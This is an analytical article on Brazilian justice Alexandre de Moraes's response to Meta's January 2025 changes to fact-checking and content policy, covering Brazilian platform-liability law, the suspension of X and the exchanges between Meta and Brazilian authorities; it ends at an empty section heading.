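# Alexandre de Moraes's response to Meta's 2025 end of US fact-checking

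## What Meta changed in January 2025 and the Brazilian law that applied

On 7 January 2025, Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosen its rules on what people may post. The next day, Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), said that social networks would keep operating in Brazil only if they obeyed Brazilian law. Brazilian prosecutors and the federal government wrote to Meta within days. Much of the dispute that followed concerned which of Meta's changes applied in Brazil and how little Brazilian law then required of a platform before a judge had ruled.

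### The announcement of 7 January

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the announcement in a video. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), he argued that Meta's moderation systems had grown so complex that they removed too much by accident. He said that wrongly removing only 1% of posts would affect millions of people. The figure was hypothetical, and he gave no measured error rate.

Since 2016 Meta had relied on outside organisations to rate the accuracy of posts. Zuckerberg began by announcing that Meta would replace these fact-checkers, whom he called "too politically biased", with Community Notes, a system borrowed from the social network X in which volunteer users write the corrections. The change initially applied only to the United States, though Meta intends to introduce notes worldwide eventually. Serrano (2025) reported in *Meta tells Brazil it will keep fact-checking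 outside of the U.S* that Meta told the Brazilian government in mid-January it would not yet end fact-checking outside the United States. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), the US programme ended on 7 April 2025, and fact-checking continues in every other country until notes launch there.

Zuckerberg gave no evidence in the video that fact-checkers were biased. Meta later made a narrower claim, that experts have political views like everyone else and that these showed in some of their choices about what to check and how. Tai Nalon, co-founder and head of the Brazilian fact-checking agency Aos Fatos, told the news agency Agência Pública that the accusation made no sense because checkers work independently and under codes of ethics (Scofield, 2025).

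Brazil kept its fact-checkers, but the second change did apply there. Zuckerberg said restrictions on "topics like immigration and gender" were out of touch with mainstream discourse and promised to drop them, and Meta rewrote its hateful conduct policy accordingly. A week later, Meta confirmed that the new policy was already in force in Brazil, according to the news site O Jacaré (2025).

Meta also narrowed its automated scanning. Its filters had looked for any breach of the rules. Now they would look only for illegal content and "high severity" violations, and Meta would wait for somebody to report anything milder. The filters would also need to be more confident before removing a post. Zuckerberg admitted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". He set no geographical limit on this change and did not explain where the line between severe and mild violations fell. The Federal Prosecution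 Service, or MPF (2025), raised that omission in a letter to Meta the next day, since two different systems of moderation now depended on the distinction. This change probably mattered more to ordinary users than the loss of fact-checkers, because the filters had covered every kind of violation and the fact-checkers dealt only with accuracy.

Meta also began recommending more political posts. It had reduced these recommendations since 2022, saying that users found the posts stressful. Under the new policy, Instagram and Threads users could ask for less political content from accounts they did not follow but could no longer switch it off, according to the BBC's *Politics content to be pushed on all Instagram and Threads users*. The change began in the United States that week and was due to take effect globally the following week. Zuckerberg's fifth point, moving moderation teams out of California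 and US-based content review to Texas, was a domestic matter.

### From fact-checks to notes

If someone in Brazil posts a doctored photograph on Facebook, Meta can handle it through the process described in its *How fact-checking works*. Software detects signs that a post may be false, such as users flagging it or commenting that they don't believe it, and Meta may show the post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Fact-checkers also find posts on their own. A checker may call sources, consult public data or authenticate the image before choosing one of six ratings: false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. The checker would rate the doctored photograph "altered". Meta then attaches a notice with the checker's explanation, warns people who are about to share the picture and notifies those who already have. It puts the same notice on identical and nearly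 identical copies. It generally leaves alone posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true.

Besides adding a notice to a false or altered post, Meta sharply reduces the number of people who see it, stops recommending it and refuses it as advertising. If an account keeps posting such material, Meta ranks all its posts lower in the feed for 90 days, and pages, groups and websites lose the ability to earn money or advertise. But Meta does not remove a post just because a fact-checker has rated it, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. Zuckerberg's complaint about censorship therefore applies more to the filters than to the fact-checkers.

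Under Community Notes, no professional has to review the photograph. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a volunteer contributor writes a note of at most 500 characters and must link to a source. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful or not helpful, and a contributor's ratings start to count only after the first ten. The system compares how contributors have rated notes in the past and publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. If a thousand like-minded contributors approve of a note about the photograph but nobody who usually disagrees with them does, the note stays hidden.

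A published note appears underneath the post. The person who posted the photograph cannot delete the note, but can ask for different contributors to review it. For two weeks the note may disappear and reappear as more ratings come in, and then its status locks. Meta imposes no penalty on the account. The largest practical difference between the two systems is that a fact-check reduces the post's circulation as well as adding information, while a note has no effect on how many people see the post.

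Meta defends the agreement rule as a guard against bias and organised campaigns to game the ratings. The Democratic Labour Party, or PDT (2025), criticised the rule in a petition to Moraes that January. It cited an analyst's point that the required agreement is never reached on the most divisive questions, so most notes on those questions never appear. Early figures are consistent with that concern. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported that by September 2025 more than 70,000 US contributors had written over 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6%, or roughly 900 notes across three very large platforms. These figures don't measure the quality of the unpublished notes, so they can't show whether the rule was too strict or the notes were poor.

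### The "secret courts" remark and Moraes

Zuckerberg ended by saying that Meta would work with Donald Trump, then two weeks from taking office, to push back on governments that were "going after American companies and pushing to censor more". He complained about European laws and Chinese bans, and said that Latin American countries had "secret courts that can order companies to quietly take things down". He argued that Meta could resist only with the US government's support.

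Zuckerberg named no country, but Correio Braziliense's *Zuckerberg põe STF na mira* (2025) reported that people in all three branches of government in Brasília, including both supporters and opponents of the court, took him to mean the STF. João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, read the remark as a direct attack on the STF. Eduardo Bolsonaro, a congressman and a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, wrote approvingly that Zuckerberg had harshly criticized Moraes without naming him.

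They had reasons. The STF issues takedown orders and investigates disinformation and crimes against democracy, and the Brazilian right had spent years denouncing it for that, more recently to Republican legislators in the United States. Moraes had blocked X across Brazil in 2024 for disobeying court orders. Scofield noted that Trump had cited that episode only weeks earlier in a US Supreme Court filing about TikTok. The remark came as a surprise partly because Meta, unlike X, had generally cooperated with Brazil's courts and had promised the electoral authorities in 2022 that it would help stop false election messages.

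Four Brazilian institutions matter to the dispute:

- The STF rules on the constitution and also runs some criminal inquiries.
- The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections and can order platforms to remove election content.
- The Attorney General's Office (AGU), which Jorge Messias headed in January 2025, represents the federal government in legal matters.
- The MPF consists of federal prosecutors who are independent of the government and can bring civil suits in the public interest as well as criminal charges.

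Moraes had held power in two of them. He sat on the STF and became president of the TSE in August 2022, shortly before that year's presidential election, but had left the TSE presidency by January 2025. At the STF he was also rapporteur of two inquiries into online disinformation. A rapporteur directs a case and can issue orders without the other justices, subject to their review. The court opened Inquiry 4.781 in March 2019 to investigate false news and threats against the STF and its members. Inquiry 4.874 concerns "digital militias", networks suspected of working online against the democratic order.

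*The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on disinformation, describes the closest match to Zuckerberg's claim about "secret courts", which occurred at the TSE. Ten days before the 2022 runoff, the court, under Moraes, gave platforms two hours to obey its takedown orders. It sealed the records of those proceedings and later refused to give journalists even overall figures. In one of the few open files, Moraes ordered the removal of 135 links from a list of more than 200 drawn up by the court's own staff. After the vote, the court blocked dozens of accounts for spreading a congresswoman's posts in support of road blockades. At least two of them had shared the posts to criticise her, and they stayed blocked for three months. Zuckerberg's word "quietly" therefore had some basis, but the TSE is a public body, not a secret court, and it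 acted under a published resolution. The STF considered a challenge to that resolution and voted nine to two not to suspend it.

### Article 19 as it stood

Brazil's main internet statute is the Marco Civil of 2014. Its drafters worried that courts would frighten platforms into deleting lawful posts, and they gave little thought to platforms' voluntary moderation. Article 19, its central provision on liability, covered only when a platform must pay for harm caused by a user's post. It did not require Meta to employ fact-checkers, label falsehoods or keep any particular rule about hateful speech.

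Under the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 12.965, de 23 de abril de 2014* (2014), a platform was liable for its users' posts only if it received a specific court order to take the content down and failed to do so by the deadline, within the technical limits of its service. The order was void unless it clearly identified the content, and Brazilian courts had taken this to mean that the person suing must supply the web address.

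Take a baker in Recife. A Facebook user writes, falsely, that she poisons her customers. She reports the post, and Meta looks at it and leaves it up. At this point Meta owes her nothing, however false the post and however clear her complaint. She goes to court, and she may use the small-claims courts, where the judge can order removal before the final judgment if the proof is unequivocal and delay threatens harm that would be hard to repair. Say the judge gives Meta 48 hours. If Meta deletes the post in time, it still owes her nothing, even for the weeks the post was visible. If the 48 hours run out and Meta could have removed the post but has not, Meta becomes liable. (The user who wrote the post is another matter, since Article 19 protects only the platform.)

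Almost the same thing happened in one of the two cases that led the STF to review Article 19. According to the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), somebody opened a fake Facebook profile in a woman's name and used it to insult people. She reported it through Facebook's own tool, but Facebook left it up. A small-claims court ordered Facebook to delete the profile, which it did, but refused her damages. She won damages on appeal because the judges thought her report should have been enough. Facebook took the case to the STF, arguing that under Article 19 it owed nothing because it had obeyed the order. In the other case, which arose before the Marco Civil, a schoolteacher sued Google over a group that students had set up to mock her on Orkut, a social network that has since closed.

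Article 19 had exceptions for intimate images published without consent, where a notice from the victim was enough to oblige the platform to act, and for copyright and child sexual abuse material, which had separate rules. The article may also not have applied to the kind of conduct Meta's announcement concerned. A federal prosecutor at the MPF, who had been investigating six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, since November 2021, argued that it did not cover a company's own failure to take measures against misinformation and online violence, because that failure is the company's conduct and not its users'.

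The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, defended the court-order rule. A platform that becomes liable when it receives a complaint will tend to delete any content complained about, since deletion costs less than a lawsuit. The group cited research showing that Brazilian appeal courts refused removal requests in more than 60% of the cases studied, which suggests that many complaints would not justify removal. The argument against the rule is that the harm is done in the weeks before a judge can act, when the platform has no legal reason to hurry.

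The trial opened on 27 November 2024, and by the time Zuckerberg spoke, three of the STF's eleven justices had voted, all to make platforms liable in more situations. Dias Toffoli voted to strike down Article 19 and make platforms liable once the victim had notified them, or even without notice for a list of grave offences. Luiz Fux also wanted platforms to be liable after notice, and wanted them to monitor actively for content such as racism, incitement to violence and calls for a coup (Castilho and Brito, 2024, *Brazil's Supreme Court and the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet*). On 18 December Luís Roberto Barroso took a middle position, under which notice would be enough for most crimes but defamation and other offences against honour would still require a court order.

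André Mendonça, the next justice to vote, then asked for more time to study the case and used the full 90 days the rules allowed (Baumert, 2025, *Brazil high court Minister Mendonça signals divergence in trial over platform liability*). Voting resumed in June 2025, and that month the court ruled the article partly unconstitutional. In January, the old rule still bound every lower court in Brazil, and Meta's lawyers could rely on it.

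## What Moraes said on 8 January 2025 and the power behind it

Moraes replied to Zuckerberg within a day, at an STF event marking the second anniversary of the riots of 8 January 2023. On that day, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, broke into the presidential palace, Congress and the court. The STF's building was among the worst damaged, and by the anniversary the justices had convicted 375 people. The event was a "conversation circle" for justices and the staff who had held off the crowd or cleaned up after it. Moraes brought up the technology companies while explaining what had caused the riots.

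### The remarks

Moraes said that social networks are not lawless lands and would continue operating in Brazil only if they respected Brazilian law, "regardless of the bravado of irresponsible big tech leaders". He added that Brazil's electoral courts and the STF had already shown that the country had laws. The quoted translation is from Costa (2025), *Justice Moraes says platforms may remain in Brazil if they respect law*, a report for the state news agency Agência Brasil. "Bravado" translates the Portuguese *bravatas*, which means boasts or empty threats.

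Folha de S.Paulo's account, reprinted in TRF1's *Clipping* (2025), a federal court's press digest, gives a longer version of what Moraes said next. He said he could not speak for the rest of the world, but he was certain that in Brazil the STF would not let anyone go on using the networks to amplify hate speech, Nazism, fascism, misogyny, homophobia and anti-democratic speech. He said it would make no difference whether this happened intentionally, negligently or only for profit, and by including negligence he went further than Article 19 then allowed.

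Moraes did not name a company, as Reuters' *Brazil judge* (2025) and DW's *Brazil says social media sites must respect domestic laws* (2025) both noted, but the timing left little doubt that he meant Meta. He was giving a speech, not a ruling, so Meta had no order to obey or appeal. None of these reports quotes him on fact-checking. Misogyny and homophobia relate more to Meta's hateful conduct policy, whose new version did apply in Brazil.

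### His argument about platforms

Moraes began with the riots, whose "primary cause", he said, was the spread of lies and the mass mobilisation that social networks had fuelled. He said right-wing extremists had taken over the networks and were using them to corrode democracy from within while pretending to believe in it. He then recounted the weeks before the attack. The day after the runoff, lorry drivers incited online by coup supporters blocked the highways, and the highway police delayed their response. Protesters then camped outside army barracks to call for a coup, and the army let them stay.

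On that account, the police and the army bear much of the blame, so it is hard to say how much belongs to the networks. In his judgments against the rioters, Moraes cited messages and videos in which they openly called for a seizure of power. These are good evidence that people organised the attack online, but weaker evidence that the platforms' own systems recruited anybody, especially since some of the traffic ran through messaging apps, where no algorithm ranks posts in a feed.

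Moraes had made his argument about the platforms' profits and knowledge more fully in 2024. On the first anniversary of the riots, he said that the platforms had pursued profit and done nothing to stop extremists from using them, according to Congresso em Foco's *Moraes defende regulamentação das redes sociais contra "populismo extremista"* (2024). In Lisbon that June, Rothenburg and Niederauer (2024) reported, he accepted that the companies might not have known about this before the riots, but said they could not claim ignorance afterwards. That knowledge would make it easier to call them negligent if they ignored the danger. In January 2025 he added that the owners wanted to escape regulation because they thought their money let them rule the world. He concluded that Brazil had to regulate them and hold them responsible.

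Moraes gives the fuller version in his book *Democracia e redes sociais* (Moraes, 2025), which began as the thesis that qualified him for a full professorship in law at the University of São Paulo. He finished the text on 17 September 2024, while X was offline in Brazil and before Meta's announcement. The book opens with legislation, chiefly the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, the Marco Civil, and a Brazilian platform bill that Congress had debated but not passed. It then discusses voters' freedom of choice, followed by the use of social networks and private messaging by what he calls extremist digital populism. The last chapter covers the electoral courts' work in 2022 and the constitutionality of the resolution behind the TSE's two-hour takedown deadlines. The book's main focus is elections rather than the riots he had emphasised in the speech. In his view,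 voters are not choosing freely if organised falsehood has shaped their beliefs.

Fact-checking has a small place in this argument. In his 2024 decision against X, Moraes quoted the journalist Patrícia Campos Mello on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false news than true news, and that true stories took six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Campos Mello concluded that debunking falsehoods was futile. If she is right, a fact-checker's label usually arrives too late, and the evidence supports removing posts more than the fact-checking programme Meta was ending.

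Gilmar Mendes, the court's longest-serving justice, spoke at the same event and called for networks to have a duty of care over illegal content, under what he calls "digital constitutionalism". This duty would require them to act against foreseeable harm without waiting for an order about each post. He pointed to European rules and said nobody should confuse this with censorship. His claim is strongest if the duty covers only speech that the law already forbids, since the state then bans no new opinions. But the company has to decide what is illegal before any judge does, which again raises the EFF's worry about over-deletion. Brazil also did not yet have such a general duty. Later that month, according to Correio Braziliense's *Estamos atrasados na regulação das redes* (2025), Mendes said that the country was behind in regulating networks and called the Marco Civil case the court's main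 business of the semester.

### The suspension of X

When Moraes said that the courts had already shown that Brazil had laws, his audience would have thought of the platform X. In April 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company would stop obeying Brazilian orders to block accounts, and Moraes made him a suspect in Inquiry 4.874. In the vote he later put to his colleagues, Moraes (2024) described what followed.

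On 7 August he ordered X to block the accounts of nine people, one of them a teenager, within two hours or pay R$50,000 a day. He also ordered it to hand over their registration data and stop the accounts from earning any money. X received the order on 12 August and did not comply. Court officers then failed to reach the company's legal representative. On 16 August Moraes gave its lawyers 24 hours to comply and threatened its local administrator with daily fines, removal from her post and arrest. X published the sealed order the next day, announced that it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff, and kept the service running.

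On 24 August, Moraes treated X and the satellite internet company Starlink as one economic group under Musk's command, which made Starlink jointly liable for X's fines. He also gave X 24 hours to name a new representative or face suspension. The deadline passed on 29 August. The following day, with the prosecutor-general's support, he suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. Anyone who used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to get around the block risked a fine of R$50,000 a day. He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but put that order on hold the same day.

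The STF's First Panel, five justices including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. Flávio Dino wrote that the size of a bank account does not give immunity from jurisdiction, Brasil de Fato reported. Luiz Fux agreed with reservations, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024).

X was offline for more than a month, as Reuters reports, rather than the two months Costa gives. Digital Policy Alert dates the suspension order to 30 August and the order restoring the service to 8 October, 39 days later. The block took effect gradually from the early hours of 31 August, according to the news agency EFE. By the end of the suspension, X had blocked the accounts and paid R$28.6 million in fines.

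X had lost a market of perhaps more than 20 million users, a figure Souza (2024) took from the US press, and had then done what Moraes first asked. This showed other technology companies that he would carry out a threat and that his colleagues would support him. But he had punished X for defying court orders, which Meta had not done.

### What he could order alone

As rapporteur, Moraes could block accounts, cut off their income, demand user data, set fines and add suspects without waiting for a vote. In the X case, Brazil's internet providers had been blocking the service for two days before the panel voted.

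The two inquiries widened that power because they had no fixed end. Inquiry 4.781, on false news and threats against the court, came to have 104 separate proceedings attached to it, according to Ramalho (2026) in *Fim do inquérito das fake news não anula atos de Moraes*, an article in Gazeta do Povo, a newspaper critical of Moraes. When new facts came up, he could open another investigation on the ground that the court needed protection, and supervise it himself. Inquiry 4.874, on digital militias, similarly let him investigate anyone he suspected of helping organised campaigns against democracy, as he had done with Musk. In January 2025 this was the quickest way for Moraes to turn his speech into an order against Meta, and a political party soon petitioned him to use it. He would still have needed a suspected crime to investigate, and ending a fact-checking contract in the United States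 is not obviously one.

### What "respect Brazilian law" could require of Meta

In January 2025, neither Article 19 nor the rest of Brazil's general law required a platform to run a fact-checking programme. Moraes cited no such duty in his long decision against X. He relied on the Marco Civil and on company law, which requires a foreign firm authorised to operate in Brazil to have a representative with power to receive lawsuits. He based the suspension itself on Article 12 of the Marco Civil, which sets that penalty for breaches of the rules on users' records and data. Applying it to a company that had ignored blocking orders required a broad reading. Election campaigns have separate rules, which the TSE sets by resolution.

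"Obey the law" could therefore demand several things of Meta:

- to keep a legal representative in Brazil;
- to block accounts or remove posts by the deadline when a judge ordered it;
- to hand over user data when a judge ordered it;
- to pay fines, and to challenge orders through appeals instead of ignoring them.

Meta was already meeting the most important of these. In the same decision, Moraes wrote that Meta and Google had carried out his blocking orders on time, "in faithful observance" of Brazilian law. By the standard he applied to X, Meta was obeying the law on 6 January 2025, and its announcement the next day did not change that. His warning would apply if Meta refused an order in Brazil, acting on Zuckerberg's promise to resist foreign takedown demands.

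Other officials read the law more broadly. The federal prosecutor who wrote to Meta that day argued that existing rules already obliged platforms to keep their services from damaging fundamental rights on a large scale, and Messias said the legal system had "antibodies" against disinformation. Both statements appear in Correio Braziliense's *Redes funcionarão sob as leis* (2025). But Messias also said Meta's decision showed that the STF needed to finish its trial on platform liability, which suggests he did not think existing law was enough. Moraes's list of forbidden speech reads best as a forecast of that trial, in which he voted in June 2025 to make platforms liable for illegal posts.

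### Objections to his powers

Musk called the orders censorship and Moraes a dictator. Moraes replied in the 2024 decision that Musk was confusing freedom of expression with a "freedom of aggression" that does not exist, and censorship with the constitution's ban on hate speech and on incitement against democracy. He cited John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain conduct that harms others, and the "clear and present danger" test from a 1919 opinion by the US justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, which American courts have since replaced with a narrower test. This reasoning supports restricting a post that incites a crime, but it gives less support to his usual remedy of blocking a whole account. Blocking an account also prevents its owner from making lawful posts in the future, and neither Mill nor Holmes was defending such a restriction.

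Critics also object that his orders reach beyond Brazil. As Moraes restated it, the August 2024 order told X to block the nine people's accounts and did not limit the block to Brazilian users. In February 2025 he confronted Rumble, a US video platform, over the blogger Allan dos Santos, whom the federal police accused of using his channel to attack institutions and discredit elections. The STF's *Pet 9935* (2025) records that a court officer could not serve Rumble with the order and that its chief executive said on X that he would go on disobeying. Moraes answers that a company offering a service in Brazil must obey Brazilian courts about acts that happen there or have effects there. That argument justifies cutting off access inside Brazil, but it doesn't settle whether a Brazilian judge may decide what Americans can read.

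The US government took up this complaint and the one about censorship. On 30 July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law against serious human rights abuse and corruption abroad that freezes property and bars entry to the United States. Hughes (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of censorship, arbitrary detention and politicised prosecutions, including that of Bolsonaro, whose trial for plotting to stay in power Moraes was overseeing. The Treasury also alleged a censorship campaign against "U.S. persons on U.S. soil", which the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted with approval. In September the Treasury also sanctioned his wife, Viviane Barci de Moraes, and the Lex Institute, a family company that owns his home.

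Jim McGovern, the congressman who co-wrote the act, protested in a letter that this use of it went against its purpose (Office of Congressman McGovern, 2025). The timing partly supports him, since Trump was also calling Bolsonaro's trial a witch hunt and threatening Brazil with a 50% tariff, as Argus Media reported.

The Treasury removed all three names on 12 December 2025 and gave no reason. Bloomberg's *US Lifts Sanctions on Brazil Judge Who Led Bolsonaro Trial* (2025) described the decision as part of a wider repair of relations between Trump and Lula. Moraes called it a victory for Brazil's judiciary, sovereignty and democracy and thanked Lula, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Lifts Magnitsky Sanctions on Brazil’s Justice Alexandre de Moraes*. The victory was more diplomatic than legal, because Washington did not withdraw its accusation. The US State Department's *Global Magnitsky Human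 Rights Accountability Act Annual Report* (2026) still gives the original grounds for the sanctions.

The most lasting objection is that one judge held too much power. While Moraes held both posts in 2022, the TSE's staff monitored social networks and wrote reports that he used in his STF inquiries. Folha de S.Paulo later reported that he had requested some of these reports informally. Barroso, then the STF's president, replied that the requests went from Moraes to Moraes and that people don't usually send official letters to themselves, according to Congresso em Foco. Barroso thus explained the missing paperwork but also conceded the point about concentrated power. The court's better answer was that other justices reviewed Moraes's decisions, as the First Panel had in the X case.

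That answer became harder to give in 2026. In September Moraes used Inquiry 4.781 to accuse a fellow justice, André Mendonça, of persecuting him. Mendonça had told the police to verify suspicious conversations between Moraes and the former owner of Banco Master, a bank at the centre of a fraud investigation. Edson Fachin, by then the STF's president, took the inquiry from Moraes. Jornal de Brasília's *Inquérito das fake news chega ao fim após 2.797 dias de controvérsias* (2026) reports that Fachin closed it on 9 November, 2,797 days after it opened and hours after the prosecutor-general asked him to. Fachin wrote that Moraes had repeatedly extended the inquiry and widened its subject without sufficiently showing that this was necessary.

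Fachin did not annul anything Moraes had done, and offshoot investigations may continue if they have a definite subject and their own grounds. Moraes can no longer use the inquiry to open new investigations in the court's defence. But Maia (2026), in *Sem inquérito das fake news, Moraes continua com casos*, reported that he kept the digital militias inquiry and the cases about the riots when he lost this one.

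## What Brazilian authorities asked Meta and what Meta answered

### The prosecutors' letter of 8 January

The first formal demand came from the MPF on the day Moraes spoke. In the MPF's *Ofício nº 101/2025* (2025), Yuri Corrêa da Luz, a federal prosecutor in São Paulo, gave the head of Facebook in Brazil 30 working days, or until about 19 February, to answer these questions:

- Would the changes apply in Brazil, and if so, from when?
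- When would Meta break with its fact-checkers there, and how many agencies would it drop?
- Which violations would count as illegal or severe, so that Meta went on looking for them, and which as minor, so that it waited for a complaint?
- Which restrictions on immigration and gender would it lift, and how would that affect its policy against hate speech?

Corrêa da Luz used a prosecutor's constitutional power to requisition information. He warned that failing to provide it would be a crime and said he might need the answers for civil suits. The letter therefore had more legal force than anything the government sent Meta that month, but it could only require the company to explain itself, not to keep its fact-checkers or rules.

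His reasons, set out in an order attached to the letter, relied largely on Meta's own statements. Earlier in the same inquiry, Meta had filed an 86-page submission listing its measures against disinformation and abuse, including partnerships with independent fact-checkers, software that found violations before anyone complained, and specific measures against hate speech. Zuckerberg had since announced that Meta would end or cut back all three, at least in some countries. This was a good reason to ask questions even if no law required fact-checking, because Meta had told prosecutors that these measures kept its users safe.

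His legal theory was weaker. He read the constitution's guarantee of access to information as a right to reliable information, and he argued that consumer law obliges platforms to protect their users' safety. He wrote that a platform might be at fault for its product's design if it moderated almost nothing or gave users no way to report abuse. But Meta planned to do neither, so his examples did not apply to it.

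Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *MPF questiona Meta sobre mudanças nas regras do Facebook e Instagram* (2025). No reply to the MPF appears to be public, but Meta answered some of the same questions when it wrote to the government five days later.

### The government's notice of 10 January

Lula called Meta's plans "extremely serious", according to a Reuters report quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Meta Says End To Fact-Checking Is Only For US* (2025). On 10 January he met ministers to discuss them. Rui Costa, his chief of staff, said Lula would not give up Brazil's sovereignty, according to Jornal Panorama Minas' *Lula não abrirá mão da soberania nacional do Brasil, diz Rui Costa*. After the meeting Messias, the head of the AGU, said the government would not let the networks turn into digital "carnage" or "barbarism". He also compared Meta's policies to an airport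 windsock, according to Mercado e Consumo.

The AGU sent Meta an extrajudicial notice that day, at Lula's request. The AGU (2025) asked for information within 72 hours but set no penalty for failing to reply. Messias said the government could go to court if Meta did not answer, Brasil de Fato reported. A judge would then have had to decide whether Meta had any obligation to the government.

The AGU asked Meta about the design of its algorithms, its "duty of care" towards users, its channels for complaints, and data on Community Notes. It did not ask whether the changes would apply in Brazil, which was the MPF's first question. The notice describes the transfer of fact-checking to users as something that would happen "from now on" and does not mention that Meta had limited it to the United States.

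The AGU had a stronger case on the hateful conduct policy, because Meta had published the new version in Portuguese the day before. The notice lists several of the changes. Meta had deleted a passage linking online hate speech to offline harm, and a rule against dehumanising women by comparing them to objects. It now allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill, and to argue for excluding people from certain jobs and spaces, such as toilets, because of their sex or gender.

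The "duty of care" was the weakest part of the notice. The AGU described it as a general duty of prevention that already bound Meta, but cited no statute imposing it. The STF was still deciding whether platforms had such a duty, so Meta could answer the question without accepting that it had one.

### Meta's reply of 13 January

Meta met the deadline with a four-page letter. Mercado e Consumo's *Meta diz à AGU que fim da checagem só vale nos EUA* gives a detailed account of it, and the PDT quoted other passages in its petition to Moraes. Set beside the AGU's questions, Meta's answers were as follows:

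| The AGU's question | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| How did the design of its algorithms protect fundamental rights? | Meta would concentrate its automated detection on severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. |
| What was it doing about gender violence, the safety of children, racism, homophobia, transphobia, suicide and hate speech? | It would keep its protections for young people and go on removing incitement to violence and credible threats. Of its content rules, it had changed only the hateful conduct policy. |
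| Was there a new channel for complaints about violations of rights? | The existing channels would stay open. |
| Would it publish data on Community Notes, including who wrote them and whether contributors disagreed? | It was introducing notes only in the United States, where people with different perspectives would decide what context was useful. |

In its first answer, Meta also partly addressed the MPF's question about severity by giving five examples of severe violations. Hateful conduct was not among them, so a homophobic post that still broke the new rules might stay up until somebody reported it.

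Meta's answer was less complete on the design of its algorithms, which also determine what people see. No account of the letter mentions Meta explaining how it ranks and recommends posts, although it was about to recommend more political content in Brazil. The accounts also don't mention a promise to publish figures on Community Notes, but this mattered less in January because Brazil had no Community Notes then.

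Meta wrote that it was ending its fact-checking programme only in the United States "at this time", in the English translation that Serrano gave. It said it would test and improve Community Notes there before expanding them to other countries. The fact-checking programme therefore continued in Brazil for the time being, but Meta did not say when it might end there or what results would lead it to expand the notes.

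Meta also said it would keep removing false information that could directly contribute to imminent physical harm or directly interfere with elections or censuses. This commitment was separate from fact-checking, and most of what fact-checkers examine is less dangerous than the falsehoods it covered.

In the letter, Meta was most explicit about hateful conduct, confirming that its new policy was already in force in Brazil. It wrote that its earlier efforts, many of them well intentioned, had expanded until it sometimes enforced its rules too strictly, "limiting legitimate political debate" and often preventing the expression it wanted to allow. It said the new policy would allow broader discussion of subjects that society was already debating.

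### One post under Meta's rules and Brazilian law

Before 7 January 2025, a Facebook user in Belo Horizonte who posted that gay people are mentally ill would have broken Meta's rules. PolitiFact's *New Meta policy lets users call LGBTQ+ people ‘mentally ill’* notes that the old policy banned insults about mental characteristics in similar terms to the new one. Meta would have removed the post if its filters had caught it or a moderator had upheld a user's report.

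Meta's *Hateful Conduct* keeps the general ban but now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". The reasons it gives are political and religious discourse about homosexuality and what it calls "transgenderism", and the common, non-literal use of words such as "weird". The post can now stay up even if hundreds of people report it. A post by the same user calling Catholics or Black people mentally ill would still break the rules, because the exception covers only gender and sexual orientation.

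Brazilian law approaches the post differently. In June 2019 the STF ruled that, until Congress passes a specific law, courts must treat homophobia and transphobia as forms of racism under a 1989 statute that criminalizes inciting discrimination or prejudice. Moraes voted with the majority. The ruling protects religious teaching, such as a priest preaching that homosexuality is a sin, but not speech that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

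The bare statement that gay people are mentally ill is therefore a disputed case. A prosecutor could argue that it degrades a whole group and so incites prejudice, and the user could reply that he was expressing a belief. A court would look at the context, and his defence would be much weaker if he had added that nobody should employ gay people. Meta's exception applies whether or not the allegation incites anything, so it can protect a post that Brazilian law punishes.

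Another exception comes even closer to conflicting with Brazilian law. Meta now allows users to argue that the armed forces, the police and schools should restrict jobs by gender, and to make the same argument about sexual orientation if they base it on religious belief. A user who writes that the Bible forbids gay people to teach is within Meta's rules, but in Brazil he may be inciting discrimination in employment, and his religious reason would not necessarily protect him.

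Under Article 19, none of this made Meta liable unless it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. Tolerating an illegal post is also different from ordering someone to publish it. To hold Meta responsible for the policy, the government would have had to rely on Corrêa da Luz's argument that a platform is responsible for its own design choices, or on a new ruling from the STF.

Meta's defence is more persuasive for some of these changes than for others. Legislatures argue about who may use which toilets or compete in women's sport, and a platform that deleted one side's posts would be interfering in politics. It is harder to see why political debate requires letting users call gay or transgender people mentally ill. As Congresso em Foco pointed out, the World Health Organization rejects the idea that being gay or transgender is an illness. Meta could also have allowed arguments about policy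 while keeping the ban on that insult. The accounts of the letter give no figures for how many legitimate posts the old rules had removed in Brazil, so outsiders could not judge from them how large the problem was.

Meta did not give Brazil its own version of the policy. In a guide to Brazil's 2026 elections, Meta still describes its Community Standards, which include the rules on hateful conduct, as applying to everyone worldwide.

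### The AGU's finding and its public hearing

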